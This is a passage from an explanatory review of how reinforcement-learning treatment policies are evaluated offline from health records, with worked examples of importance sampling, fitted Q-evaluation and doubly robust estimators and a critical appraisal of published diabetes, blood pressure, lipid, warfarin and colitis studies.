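The regression must still be flexible enough. A package that fitted linear models did consistently worse than POLAR in the same simulation. Regression Q-learning also has no safeguard against sparse data. With 25 dose combinations and about 8,100 sepsis patients, its first-stage recommendations varied widely, and it proposed vasopressor doses that Zhang and colleagues considered dangerously high. In diabetes, regression would be a sensible first choice for deciding whether to add one of two common drugs when metformin is no longer enough. For thirteen actions over years of visits, a better start would be a cautious offline method, compared with behaviour cloning.

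## How can a policy be valued before any patient is treated by it?

To check whether a learned policy beats behaviour cloning, an analyst needs the value of each. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates these values from the records of doctors who followed neither policy. The analyst can give extra weight to patients whose recorded care matches the new policy, or fit a model of what follows each treatment and use its predictions. Many recent studies do both. All of these methods need the three assumptions behind what-if answers, and an unrecorded reason for treatment can bias them all.

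### Weighting the patients whose care matches

In the metformin example, the g-formula gave a success rate of 78% if every patient received the second drug. Weighting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 400 have high glucose and 600 do not. Doctors add the drug for 320 of the 400 (80%), and 192 of those reach target. They add it for 60 of the 600 (10%), and 54 of those reach target. Each treated patient with high glucose represents 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and each treated patient without it represents 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate is (192 × 1.25 + 54 × 10)/1,000 = 78%.

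*Importance sampling* extends this to a sequence of visits. Under the clinician policy $b$, the probability of a patient's whole record is

$$P(S_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} b(A_t \mid S_t)\;P(R_t, S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

Under the new policy, $\pi$ replaces $b$ and nothing else changes, because a patient's response to a drug does not depend on who chose it. When the analyst divides one probability by the other, every term about the patient cancels. What remains is the patient's weight, and the estimate is the weighted average of the total rewards of all $n$ patients:

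$$W_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(A_{i,t} \mid S_{i,t})}{b(A_{i,t} \mid S_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\, G_i$$

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, applied importance sampling, an older statistical technique, to reinforcement learning. It needs no model of the disease. The estimate of a new policy's value is correct on average if the clinicians' policy is known and they had some chance of choosing every treatment the new policy might choose in the same situation.

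The problem with importance sampling is that it uses very few patients. Suppose a policy always recommends one particular treatment, and doctors give that treatment with probability 0.25 at each of five visits. A patient who received it at all five visits gets a weight of 4 to the fifth power, or 1,024, and everyone else gets 0. In Zheng and colleagues' New York cohort of 16,665 patients, we would expect only about 16 to match. Over twelve visits, the median in that cohort, the weight would be nearly 17 million and the expected number of matching patients would be 0.001.

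Ordinary importance sampling also wastes information. It multiplies the reward from the first visit by the ratios for all five visits, although later prescriptions cannot affect an earlier HbA1c. Those later ratios average 1, so they add only noise. *Per-decision* importance sampling leaves them out:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\rho_{i,1:t}\,R_{i,t}, \qquad \rho_{i,1:t} = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(A_{i,k} \mid S_{i,k})}{b(A_{i,k} \mid S_{i,k})}$$

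In the example, the first reward now has a weight of 4 and draws on about 4,166 patients. The third has a weight of 64 and draws on 260, and the last still draws on 16. This helps when the reward is based on HbA1c and comes at every visit, but not when the reward is for surviving without complications and comes only at the end.

*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

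$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\, G_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

Suppose every patient would collect exactly 10 points whatever the treatment. If 12 patients happen to match in the five-visit example, ordinary importance sampling gives 7.4, and if 20 match it gives 12.3. The weighted version gives 10 both times, because its estimate always stays within the range of totals that patients actually collected. But in small samples it is biased towards the value of the doctors' own decisions. With a single patient, the weight cancels and the estimate is whatever that patient collected under the doctor's care. The bias fades as records accumulate. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the weighted per-decision version as the most practical of the family.

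Unequal record lengths also cause a problem, because short records match a policy more easily. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, valued a sepsis policy that made a decision every four hours. The patients whose treatment matched it had stayed for 3.7 intervals on average, compared with 13 in the whole dataset. A *per-horizon* estimator weights records of each length separately, then combines the groups according to their shares of all patients. But those shares reflect the doctors' care, so the method misses any benefit a policy brings by changing how long patients live and stay in the records.

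A newer approach, *marginalised* importance weighting, avoids the long product by comparing how often patients would be in a given state and receive a given treatment under the new policy with how often this happens in the records. A patient's fifth visit can then contribute even if the first four prescriptions differed from the new policy's, provided that the state captures everything relevant about the past. The analyst has to estimate the ratio of these two frequencies, which is hard. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that recalibrating the estimated ratios cut the average error in policy value from 2.99 to 0.71 on one set of standard benchmarks and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a pole-balancing task, neither of which involved patients.

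### How many patients is the estimate based on?

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the weighted sample:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

If six patients have weights 10, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the weights sum to 15 and their squares to 107, so the effective sample size is 15²/107, or about 2.1. Without the first patient, it would be 5²/7, or about 3.6. A sample can therefore look more informative because it lacks the kind of patient who should count most.

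In the five-visit example, all the matching patients have equal weight, so the effective sample size is 16. If total rewards have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error is about 1 point, compared with 0.03 for the average of the whole cohort.

Real studies have run into the same problem. Only 25 of the 3,855 test patients in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis study had a weight above zero. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. The problem can also occur when records are short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs to prevent clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with just two decisions each. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, or about 94 patients, which Rhee attributes mainly to a treatment that doctors seldom prescribed. Rhee suggests that importance sampling needs an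 effective sample size of at least 10% of the cohort. The absolute number matters more for precision, since 1% of 100,000 patients (1,000) gives a more precise estimate than 10% of 500 (50).

Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that allow several treatments in each state. Suppose the five-visit policy gives its preferred treatment half the time and otherwise chooses among the rest in the same proportions as the doctors. The ratio at each visit is then 2 if the doctor gave the preferred treatment and 2/3 if not, and the effective sample size rises from 16 to about 3,950. The estimate applies to this softened policy and is of little use for judging the strict one. But the softened policy may be closer to how a doctor who sometimes overrules the advice would treat patients.

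### Estimating the clinician policy

Nobody knows the probabilities in the denominator, so the analyst estimates them with a model that predicts the treatment from the patient's state. This could be a logistic regression, a neural network or a method that finds the most similar patients and counts the treatments they received. The model must be *calibrated* as well as accurate in predicting the doctor's choice. If it gives a group of patients a 25% chance of a treatment, about a quarter of them should have received it.

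Small errors in the estimated probabilities multiply over visits. If the true probability is 0.25 at each visit but the model gives 0.20, the five-visit weight becomes 3,125 instead of 1,024. If the model gives 0.30, the weight is 412. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that inflates every patient's weight by the same factor, but in practice the errors differ between patients. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that an average error of 0.06 in these probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50% in a simulated 15-step navigation task.

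Raghu and colleagues compared models of the clinician policy in sepsis. Among the sickest patients, a neural network put about 43% of its probability on the wrong treatments, against 20% for a method based on similar patients. This comparison somewhat favours the second method, because they also used similar patients to define the right treatments. In a fairer test, they split the patients into two groups, used the decisions of the first group's doctors as the "new policy", whose average outcome they knew, and estimated that outcome from the second group. With a random split and weighted importance sampling, the mean squared error was 4.04 for the neural network and 2.48 for the method based on similar patients.

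An estimated clinician policy can work better than the true one. If doctors prescribe a drug with probability 0.25 but 30 of 100 patients happen to get it, weights of 4 make those 30 patients count as 120. The observed rate of 0.30 gives weights of 3.33, which add up to 100. In *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found that, for this reason, estimating the probabilities from the same data often lowered the error.

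Analysts commonly limit extreme weights. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) sets a minimum of 0.0001 for each estimated probability, truncates the ratios and repeats the analysis without truncation. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes the estimated clinician policy with 5% of a policy that picks treatments at random. With 25 treatments, this would keep every treatment's probability at 0.2% or more.

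The metformin example shows how clipping can bias an estimate. The weights were 1.25 and 10, and capping them at 5 raises the effective sample size from 154 to 245. But the weighted estimate falls from 78% to 73%, closer to the misleading 65% among all treated patients, because the 60 treated patients without high glucose should represent 600 patients and now represent only 300. Clipping reduces variance by removing part of the correction that the weights were meant to make. If the estimate changes a great deal when the cap changes, it depends heavily on a few patients.

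### Predicting instead of weighting

*Model-based* evaluation simulates the policy. The analyst fits a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and treatment, starts it from real patients' first visits, lets the policy choose each treatment and averages the total rewards. The g-formula calculation was a small example of this, using three easily estimated proportions. Simulating 49 measurements over many visits is less reliable because errors in each simulated visit carry into the next. The estimates vary little from sample to sample, but Jiang and Li warn that their bias is hard to quantify from the data.

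*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) skips the simulation and estimates the policy's Q-values directly. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed it as a series of ordinary regressions. The policy stays fixed throughout. With $Q_0$ set to zero, round $k$ first computes a target for every recorded visit:

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_{k-1}(s', a')$$

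It then regresses $y$ on $s$ and $a$ to obtain $Q_k$. At a patient's last visit the target is simply $r$. After $K$ rounds, the estimated value is the average Q-value at the first visit, using the treatments that the policy would choose:

$$\hat V_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid S_{i,1})\, Q_K(S_{i,1}, a)$$

For example, a policy might step up treatment when HbA1c is high and change nothing when it is on target. In the records, 60% of patients with high HbA1c reach target after a step up, and 90% of patients on target stay there with no change. The reward is +1 for being on target at the next visit and −1 otherwise, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and visits continue indefinitely. The first regression gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for patients with high HbA1c and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for those on target. In the second round, the value for high HbA1c becomes 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2)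 = 0.70, and the value for patients on target becomes 1.47. Each round adds the discounted expected reward from one more visit. The values settle at 6.44 and 7.26, so if half the patients start in each state, the policy's value is 6.85.

The main attraction of FQE for long records is that no patient has to match the policy at every visit. A single visit at which a doctor stepped up treatment is useful, whatever that doctor did later. But FQE relies on the Markov assumption and on a regression flexible enough to fit the true Q-values. Le and colleagues proved an upper bound on its error that grows with the misfit of the regression and with the mismatch between the records and the situations that new policies could create. The bound multiplies those errors by 30 at $\gamma$ = 0.9 and by 995 at $\gamma$ = 0.99. These are worst cases, but they show how a small misfit at each visit can become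 a large error in the total. The way analysts prepare the records also matters. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found that FQE was far too optimistic after binning in a diabetes simulator.

### Why the learner's own Q-values are not an evaluation

Learning a policy also produces a Q-value for every treatment, but the average of the highest Q-values tends to overestimate the policy's value because their training targets include a maximum. FQE takes no maximum, because the policy is fixed before the regressions begin. Across about 450 training runs on the stroke registry, Rhee found that the learners' own values were between 5 and 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. FQE estimates can also be wrong, but the gap is too large to treat the two as interchangeable. Conservative Q-learning has an additional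 problem, because its penalty deliberately changes the Q-values.

Running FQE on the same patients used to learn a policy does not correct an inflated value. If the learner picked a treatment that did best in the records only by luck, FQE uses the same lucky results and, in the simplest one-visit case, returns exactly the same inflated value. Data from new patients would give a correct value on average. Jiang and Li also require the policy to be independent of the evaluation data for importance sampling and doubly robust estimates. The 2026 study of language-model policies for sepsis uses FQE models separate from the model that selects treatments, and averages three of them for each policy.

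### Correcting the predictions with weights

A *doubly robust* estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses weighted patients to correct its errors. In the metformin example, if a model correctly predicts 60% success for treated patients with high glucose but predicts 70% for the others, whose true rate is 90%, its estimate for the whole group is 66%. The 60 treated patients without high glucose each have a weight of 10, and their success rate was 20 percentage points higher than predicted. The correction adds 60 × 10 × 0.2/1,000 = 12 percentage points, which raises the estimate to the correct value of 78%.

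If the model is right but the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero, so multiplying them by the wrong weights leaves the estimate at 78%. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. With the faulty model and a weight of 5 instead of 10, it is 72%.

For a sequence, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every visit, working backwards from the last:

$$\hat V_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid S_t)\,\hat Q(S_t,a) + \frac{\pi(A_t \mid S_t)}{b(A_t \mid S_t)}\Big(R_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(S_t, A_t)\Big)$$

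Here $\hat V_{T+1}$ is 0, $\hat Q$ usually comes from FQE or a model of the patient, and the estimate is the average of $\hat V_1$ over patients. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the model of the clinician policy or the Q-function is right. It is "robust" to an error in one of these two models, but not to unrecorded causes or treatments that nobody received.

The estimator can also remain very noisy, because even a good Q-function cannot predict the chance events in a patient's life. It shrinks the errors that the weights multiply, but at the fifth visit of the earlier example the remaining error is still multiplied by 1,024. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) proves for single decisions that the variance grows in proportion to one over the probability of the recommended treatment. To reduce the noise, Thomas and Brunskill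 (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, divide by the sum of the weights, as in weighted importance sampling, which adds a little bias. They also proposed MAGIC, which blends this weighted doubly robust estimate with a purely model-based one to minimise the expected error. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found no estimator that was best across their simulated tasks.

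Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEN*, used a doubly robust estimator with separate FQE models to evaluate a policy for tube feeding in intensive care. The learned policy scored 9.48 and the clinicians 8.11. To convert these scores into mortality rates, they grouped the clinicians' patients by predicted reward and recorded the mortality in each group. On the resulting curve, the policy's score corresponded to an estimated mortality of 18.8%, compared with 22.8% for the clinicians. This conversion needs more caution than the doubly robust estimate itself, because the patients with high predicted rewards include those who were less ill to begin with, and a different feeding policy cannot change how ill a patient was at the start.

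### Confidence intervals

A strict interval uses only the possible range of the estimates. Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Li cite, gives a margin of $B\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $B$ is the range of one patient's contribution and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. If total rewards lie between 0 and 10 in the five-visit example, a weighted reward can range from 0 to 10,240. With $n = 16{,}665$ patients, the 95% margin is ±108, which is useless because the value is already known to lie between 0 and 10.

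Most analysts compute the 95% interval with a normal approximation or the *bootstrap*. For the bootstrap, they draw patients at random from the records with replacement until they have a new sample of the same size, repeat the estimate, and do this several hundred times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. They should draw whole patients, because visits by the same person are related, and refit the clinician policy and the Q-function each time so that the interval includes the uncertainty in both. But if only 16 patients match the policy, the matching patients in every new sample come from those same 16, so analysts cannot learn from the bootstrap how different another 16 might have been.

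Some studies report how much their results vary across repeated splits of the data. Rhee used five splits with three random seeds each and treated the 15 results as separate observations. Because the training sets share most of their patients, the usual formula gives confidence intervals that are too narrow, and Rhee reports a correction for this overlap.

With health records, a narrow interval above the value of the existing policy is weaker evidence of safe deployment than *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests. These intervals measure how much the estimate would vary with another sample of patients, so a badly biased model can still give a narrow interval around the wrong value.

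### When nobody received the recommended treatment

Evaluation needs support only for the policy being judged. Where that support is lacking, each estimator fills the gap in its own way.

Suppose 1,000 patients, 100 of them with kidney failure, each have a single visit, and a policy gives them all metformin. Doctors gave it to half of the 900 patients with healthy kidneys and to none of those with kidney failure. The average reward on metformin is 2 for patients with healthy kidneys and would be −5 for those with kidney failure, so the policy's true value is 1.3.

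| Estimator | Estimate | Treatment of the 100 patients with kidney failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or per-decision importance sampling | 1.8 | Counts their reward as 0 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.0 | Leaves them out and rescales the rest |
| Model-based evaluation or FQE | 2.0 | Predicts the same benefit as in healthy kidneys |
| Doubly robust | 2.0 | Keeps the model's prediction, with no treated patient to correct it |

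The model-based and FQE results assume that the model extrapolates from healthy kidneys. A different model could give almost any estimate, and the doubly robust estimate would change with it. Clipping does not help, because no patient with kidney failure has a weight that could be clipped. A bootstrap interval would not widen to include the missing harm either.

Most of the estimates in the table agree, but all of them are too high. Zhao advises reporting several estimators but treating their agreement only as a diagnostic, since the estimators share assumptions. The ordinary weights add up to 900 instead of 1,000, which is a better clue to the problem. Counting treated patients by kidney function would reveal the gap in the records directly. The analyst could then change the policy to follow the doctors' usual care in kidney failure and evaluate that version, since the records contain outcomes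 for it.

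## What have learned policies been reported to achieve in chronic disease?

Researchers in chronic disease often use simpler methods than this to estimate a policy's value. They compare outcomes at visits where the doctor happened to make the policy's choice with outcomes at all other visits, or they predict the outcome of the policy's choice from similar patients who received it. Five studies show the range, including the New York diabetes study by Zheng and colleagues and the Singapore diabetes study by Sun and colleagues. Oh, Lee and Park built a policy for choosing blood pressure drugs for Korean patients in *Precision Medicine for Hypertension Patients with Type 2 Diabetes via Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Zhou, Luo and colleagues built Duramax, a policy for prescribing cholesterol-lowering and related drugs in Hong Kong, in *Optimizing long-term prevention of cardiovascular disease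 with reinforcement learning*, later published in a journal as *Optimizing long term disease prevention with reinforcement learning* (2025). Li, Liu and Kang built a policy for adjusting the strength of herbal prescriptions for Chinese patients with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026).

| | Zheng and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
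|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16,665 with type 2 diabetes | 189,520 with type 2 diabetes | 14,934 with hypertension and diabetes | 62,870 for learning and 454,361 for testing, none with cardiovascular disease at the start | 1,181 with colitis in remission |
| State | Test results and prescriptions over six months | 49 numbers | 108 groups | 200 risk levels, with or without earlier lipid drugs | Six measures, including inflammation and adherence |
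| Actions | Drug classes and combinations | Changes to glucose drugs; classes of blood pressure and lipid drugs | 14 single, double or triple therapies | Lipid drugs at specific doses | Reduced, standard or intensified herbs |
| Reward | Fall in HbA1c, blood pressure or predicted cardiovascular risk | Reaching targets; avoiding complications and death | Quality-adjusted life years, less drug costs | No cardiovascular disease, less a small penalty per drug | Gain in remission at the next visit |
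| Algorithm | DQN | Guideline filter, then Double DQN | Q-learning with a table | Policy iteration | Model of the next reward |
| Comparators | Doctors | Doctors | Doctors and a second learned model | Doctors, random drug, no drug | Doctors, random choice, three fixed tiers |
| Evaluation | Outcomes of similar patients | Agreeing visits against others, adjusted | Outcomes by rate of agreement | Importance sampling; agreeing decisions against others | Reward model; agreeing visits against others |
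| Main result | HbA1c of 7.80% against 8.09% where policy and doctor differed | Odds of reaching the HbA1c target 1.73 times as high at agreeing visits | Fewer complications and lower blood pressure with more agreement | Value of 93 against 68 for doctors | Value of 0.552 against 0.063 for doctors |

### Diabetes

Zheng and colleagues trained one policy each for glucose, blood pressure and cardiovascular risk, and a fourth for all three together. In the test data, the first three matched the doctor's prescription at 86.1%, 82.9% and 98.4% of visits, and the joint policy at 71.1%. Where a policy and the doctor differed, the team estimated the policy's outcome by averaging the outcomes of the most similar visits at which doctors had prescribed what the policy recommended. At the visits where the glucose policy differed, the estimated mean HbA1c was 7.80%, compared with 8.09% under the doctors'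 prescriptions. These were only 13.9% of visits, so the gain averaged over all visits is about 0.04 percentage points, though Zheng and colleagues call the improvements across the three conditions substantial.

The blood pressure result is weaker than it looks. Where the joint policy differed from the doctors, it appeared to halve the share of systolic readings above 140 mmHg, from 20.5% to 9.6%, yet the mean fell by less than 0.2 mmHg. The policy's readings are averages over several patients, which vary less than single patients' readings, so fewer of them exceed a high cut-off whatever the treatment. The size of this effect can be estimated for the policy trained on blood pressure alone. Its standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 16 mmHg for the recorded readings and 8.5 for the averaged ones. If the readings were normally distributed and the mean did not change, between 18%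 and 19% of the averaged readings would exceed 140. The study reports 16%, against 27% under the doctors, so most of that improvement probably comes from the averaging.

As a check, the team predicted HbA1c under the doctors' own prescriptions, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the recorded values. That is reassuring about the predictions, but HbA1c changes slowly, so a method that left out the drug could do nearly as well.

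Sun and colleagues used rules drawn from guidelines and expert experience to select candidate drugs, and a policy learned with Double DQN then ranked only those candidates. For example, the rules did not allow a higher dose of metformin in patients with poor kidney function. Doctors had prescribed the top-ranked glucose treatment at 43% of test visits. Three to six months later, HbA1c was below 7% for 61% of those visits and 22% of the others.

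Most of that gap of 40 percentage points reflects how well controlled the patients already were. Policy and doctor agreed at 91% of visits where HbA1c was below 7%, 16% where it was between 7% and 9%, and 19% where it was above 9%. If agreement made no difference within any of these groups, the study's counts imply that 60% of the agreeing visits and 23% of the others would still have ended on target, a gap of 37 points. Comparing visits within each group leaves a difference of 5 to 8 points. To account for this, Sun and colleagues adjusted for HbA1c, age, kidney function and a dozen other factors, which gave the odds ratio of 1.73. They found no clear difference in hypoglycaemia and concluded that the system has good potential to help doctors improve outcomes.

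The researchers calculated the share of each patient's visits at which the doctor and the policy agreed, then related it to later complications, adjusting for predicted risk at the start. For glucose drugs, full agreement was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of a heart attack than no agreement. The association with stroke could be due to chance. These results are weak evidence of cause because agreement was measured over the same years in which the complications developed. When a patient's diabetes worsens, they leave the group for whom doctors and the policy nearly always agree, and they also become more likely to have a heart attack.

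### Blood pressure and cholesterol

Oh and colleagues sorted Korean patients into 108 states by complications, age, duration of disease, blood pressure and weight. Their reward is based on the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in perfect health as 1 and death as 0. They subtract a fraction for each health problem, convert the result to money and subtract the cost of the drugs. By their figures, moving an otherwise healthy younger patient of normal weight from the highest blood pressure group to the lowest gains about 0.19 quality-adjusted life years. This large reward for lowering blood pressure may explain why the policy recommended two or three drugs more often than doctors did.

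The study reports 85% agreement with doctors for men and 81% for women, measured as a share of states rather than patients. In each state, Oh and colleagues compared the policy's choice with the most common prescription, and the two matched in 92 of the 108 states for men and 88 for women. Every state counts equally, however few patients it has, and with fourteen options the most common prescription may have gone to only a minority of a state's patients. They also took the lower agreement of a second learned model, 79% and 76%, as evidence that theirs performs better, although a policy that simply copied the most common prescription would reach 100% agreement.

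Oh and colleagues report that patients whose treatment more often matched a learned policy had fewer complications and lower blood pressure, and conclude that following the policy has a positive effect on treatment. However, they compared plain averages between groups without adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start, so the comparison cannot support that conclusion.

The Hong Kong study is much larger, and its outcome is disease itself, defined as a first diagnosis of coronary heart disease, stroke, heart failure or peripheral artery disease. Zhou and colleagues used a survival model to give each risk factor a weight, added up the weights for each patient and divided the totals into 200 levels. For example, a patient with diabetes and an LDL cholesterol of 3 mmol/L has roughly the same risk as one without diabetes at 5 mmol/L. This grouping puts many patients in each state, but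 the policy then treats the two patients in this example alike, although a drug that lowers cholesterol may not help them equally.

To find the best drug for each level, Zhou and colleagues counted how often patients on each drug moved from one level to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than 20 times. They then used *policy iteration*, which alternates between calculating the current policy's value in a model based on these counts and switching each state to the drug with the highest Q-value, until nothing changes. They tested the resulting policy, Duramax, on patients from other districts of Hong Kong. Its value, estimated by importance sampling, was 93, compared with 68 for clinicians, 57 for a randomly chosen drug and 10 for no drug. *Optimizing long term disease prevention with reinforcement learning* also reports that cardiovascular risk was 6% lower when clinicians'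 decisions matched the policy.

Zhou and colleagues call this performance superior, though they say prospective trials are essential before widespread use. The scores for the two simplest policies, giving a random drug and giving no drug, are a reason for doubt. Lipid drugs do prevent heart attacks, but many people without cardiovascular disease stay free of it for years with or without treatment. It is therefore odd that a random drug beats no drug by 47 points when Duramax beats clinicians by 25. One possible cause is the use of ordinary rather than weighted importance sampling.

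The selection of patients also limits the study's findings. Zhou and colleagues kept about a third of the available records, choosing patients with complete lipid tests and clear-cut prescriptions. They excluded anyone who had a lipid drug for 1% to 50% of any interval between tests. The results therefore describe people who take their tablets fairly steadily or not at all, and leave out many of the patients who are hardest to treat.

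### Warfarin and coronary disease

Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Too little fails to protect them and too much causes bleeding, so clinics adjust the dose to keep the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, within a narrow range. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch and colleagues, 2024) used data from the warfarin groups of four large drug trials, which avoided some of the defects of routine records. The data covered 28,232 patients on six continents, followed for a median of 22 months, and included 892,333 doses, each paired with the response to it. The study used a version of batch-constrained Q-learning that allows the time between decisions to vary.

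These trial data are cleaner and more complete than clinic records because staff followed a plan to collect them and monitors checked them. But the trials randomised patients between warfarin and a newer drug, not between warfarin doses, so a policy learned from them still depends on the assumption that every reason for each dose was recorded.

*Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose*, a Chinese study of warfarin after heart valve surgery, reports one of the largest gains for any policy in long-term medication, though it covers only the hospital stay. The researchers divided 10,408 patients into training, validation and test groups and defined an excellent response as leaving hospital with an INR between 1.8 and 2.5 without ever exceeding 3.0. The excellent response rate was 80.8% for the learned policy and 41.6% for clinicians. The clinicians' rate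 was observed in real patients, but the policy's must be a prediction because the test patients had received the clinicians' doses.

*Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing* describes one way such predictions can go wrong in individual patients. In its simulations, a deep reinforcement learning policy gives the same dose to all patients with the same recorded characteristics and INR, even though their responses to warfarin differ greatly. To bring the weakest responders into the target INR range, the policy has to start with a high dose. This sends the strongest responders above the range, and the policy then has to cut their dose sharply. A dosing method that learns from each patient's earlier responses can avoid much of this. The policy also failed to learn sensible doses for very high INRs, where a mistake could be most dangerous.

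In coronary artery disease, the main decision is whether to reopen or bypass a narrowed artery or to rely on drugs. Ghasemi and colleagues applied offline reinforcement learning to treatment choice in a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to their group's University of Calgary project page, *Leveraging Machine Learning to Enable Precision Coronary Artery Disease Patient Care*, the aim is to develop a tool to inform this decision, using clinical data that Alberta has collected since 1995. Earlier, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) combined reinforcement learning with imitation of clinicians in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, aiming both to improve outcomes and to learn from good practice.

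EMJ's *Coronary Artery Disease AI Revealed Practice Gaps* describes a study of more than 41,000 adults who had angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, between 2009 and 2019. Learned policies had higher expected rewards than physicians in most analyses. Treatment decisions differed between men and women and between hospitals, enough to affect what a policy learned and to reduce its performance in a new group. The researchers reduced this loss by retraining a policy on 10% of the new group's data. A hospital that adopts a policy from elsewhere may need to do the same, and would then have to evaluate the retrained policy.

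### Ulcerative colitis

Li and colleagues worked with 4,141 transitions between scheduled visits, at which the program chose reduced, standard or intensified herbal treatment. They fitted a model that predicts the gain in remission by the next visit, then subtracted a penalty for intensifying treatment in patients whose disease was quiet. The score they report is the predicted gain alone, without the penalty:

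| Policy | Estimated average reward |
|---|---|
| Always intensify | 0.864 |
| Learned policy | 0.552 |
| Doctors | 0.063 |
| Random choice | 0.061 |
| Always standard | −0.002 |
| Always reduce | −0.669 |

The simple rule of always intensifying treatment easily beats the learned policy on this score. Li and colleagues reply that this rule ignores cost, the burden of taking many drugs and the safety monitoring required for indigo naturalis, one of the herbs. This is fair, but the comparison then needs a score that includes the penalty for every policy, and the published values do not include it. The case for the learned policy depends on the size of a penalty that its designers chose.

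Doctors scored the same as a random choice among the three tiers. They may adjust herbs with little regard to inflammation, since Li and colleagues say that most doctors go by symptoms, or the model may miss whatever guides them. Patients were in remission at the next visit after 70.0% of the visits where doctor and policy agreed and 59.6% of the others. Li and colleagues accept that this difference may simply reflect better-managed patients. They tested their separate model for predicting relapse on an outside group of 96 patients, but not the treatment policy. They call the policy "hypothesis-generating", which seems right, and have made the patient-level data public, so others can score the missing comparisons.

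### Where the policies depart from doctors

Agreement ranges from 29% of visits in the colitis study to 98% for lipid drugs in New York, but neither figure is strong evidence of quality. A random choice among the three tiers would agree with doctors a third of the time, and the colitis policy agreed less often than that because it intensified treatment so frequently. In New York, statins made up 89% of lipid prescriptions, so always recommending a statin would have produced most of the agreement. That policy also took recent prescriptions as input, so it could agree with doctors at visit after visit by renewing what the patient already took.

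The policies' departures from doctors' decisions are more informative, and in four of the five studies they are mostly towards more treatment. The Singapore policy used more drugs and more insulin than doctors when HbA1c was above 7%. The Korean policy favoured drug combinations. When patients were ranked by calprotectin, a stool test for inflammation, the colitis policy intensified treatment for 43% of the lowest tenth and 99% of the highest tenth. The largest departure was in the Hong Kong study, where clinicians started a lipid drug for 4% of patients not yet taking one and Duramax would have done so for 48%, usually with a low dose of simvastatin.

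Undertreatment is a real problem in chronic disease, and the policies may have identified it, but their rewards also favor more treatment. Zheng and colleagues gave no penalty for side effects, and Zhou and colleagues set theirs by hand after looking at the resulting decisions. Sun and colleagues point out that a doctor may repeat a prescription because the patient does not want to change it, and that the record does not show this. Zhou and colleagues suggest that worries about side effects may explain why so few patients started a statin. If so, part of the apparent room for improvement is treatment that doctors offered and patients refused, and patients may refuse it again when a policy recommends it.

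### Outcomes and missing comparators

The clearest gains are in surrogate markers or short-term results. Zheng and colleagues measured HbA1c, blood pressure and a risk score calculated partly from blood pressure and cholesterol, so their cardiovascular result is an estimated risk rather than a count of events such as heart attacks. The colitis study measured outcomes only one visit ahead. Evidence on lasting harm comes from Singapore, Korea and Hong Kong, and much of it compares patients whose doctors' choices matched the policy with patients whose doctors chose differently. Duramax's value of 93 combines cardiovascular disease with drug penalties on an arbitrary scale, so its 25-point advantage cannot be converted into strokes or heart attacks avoided. All these results come from past records. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) went further in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes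 with reinforcement learning*, testing RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses, in a proof-of-concept trial.

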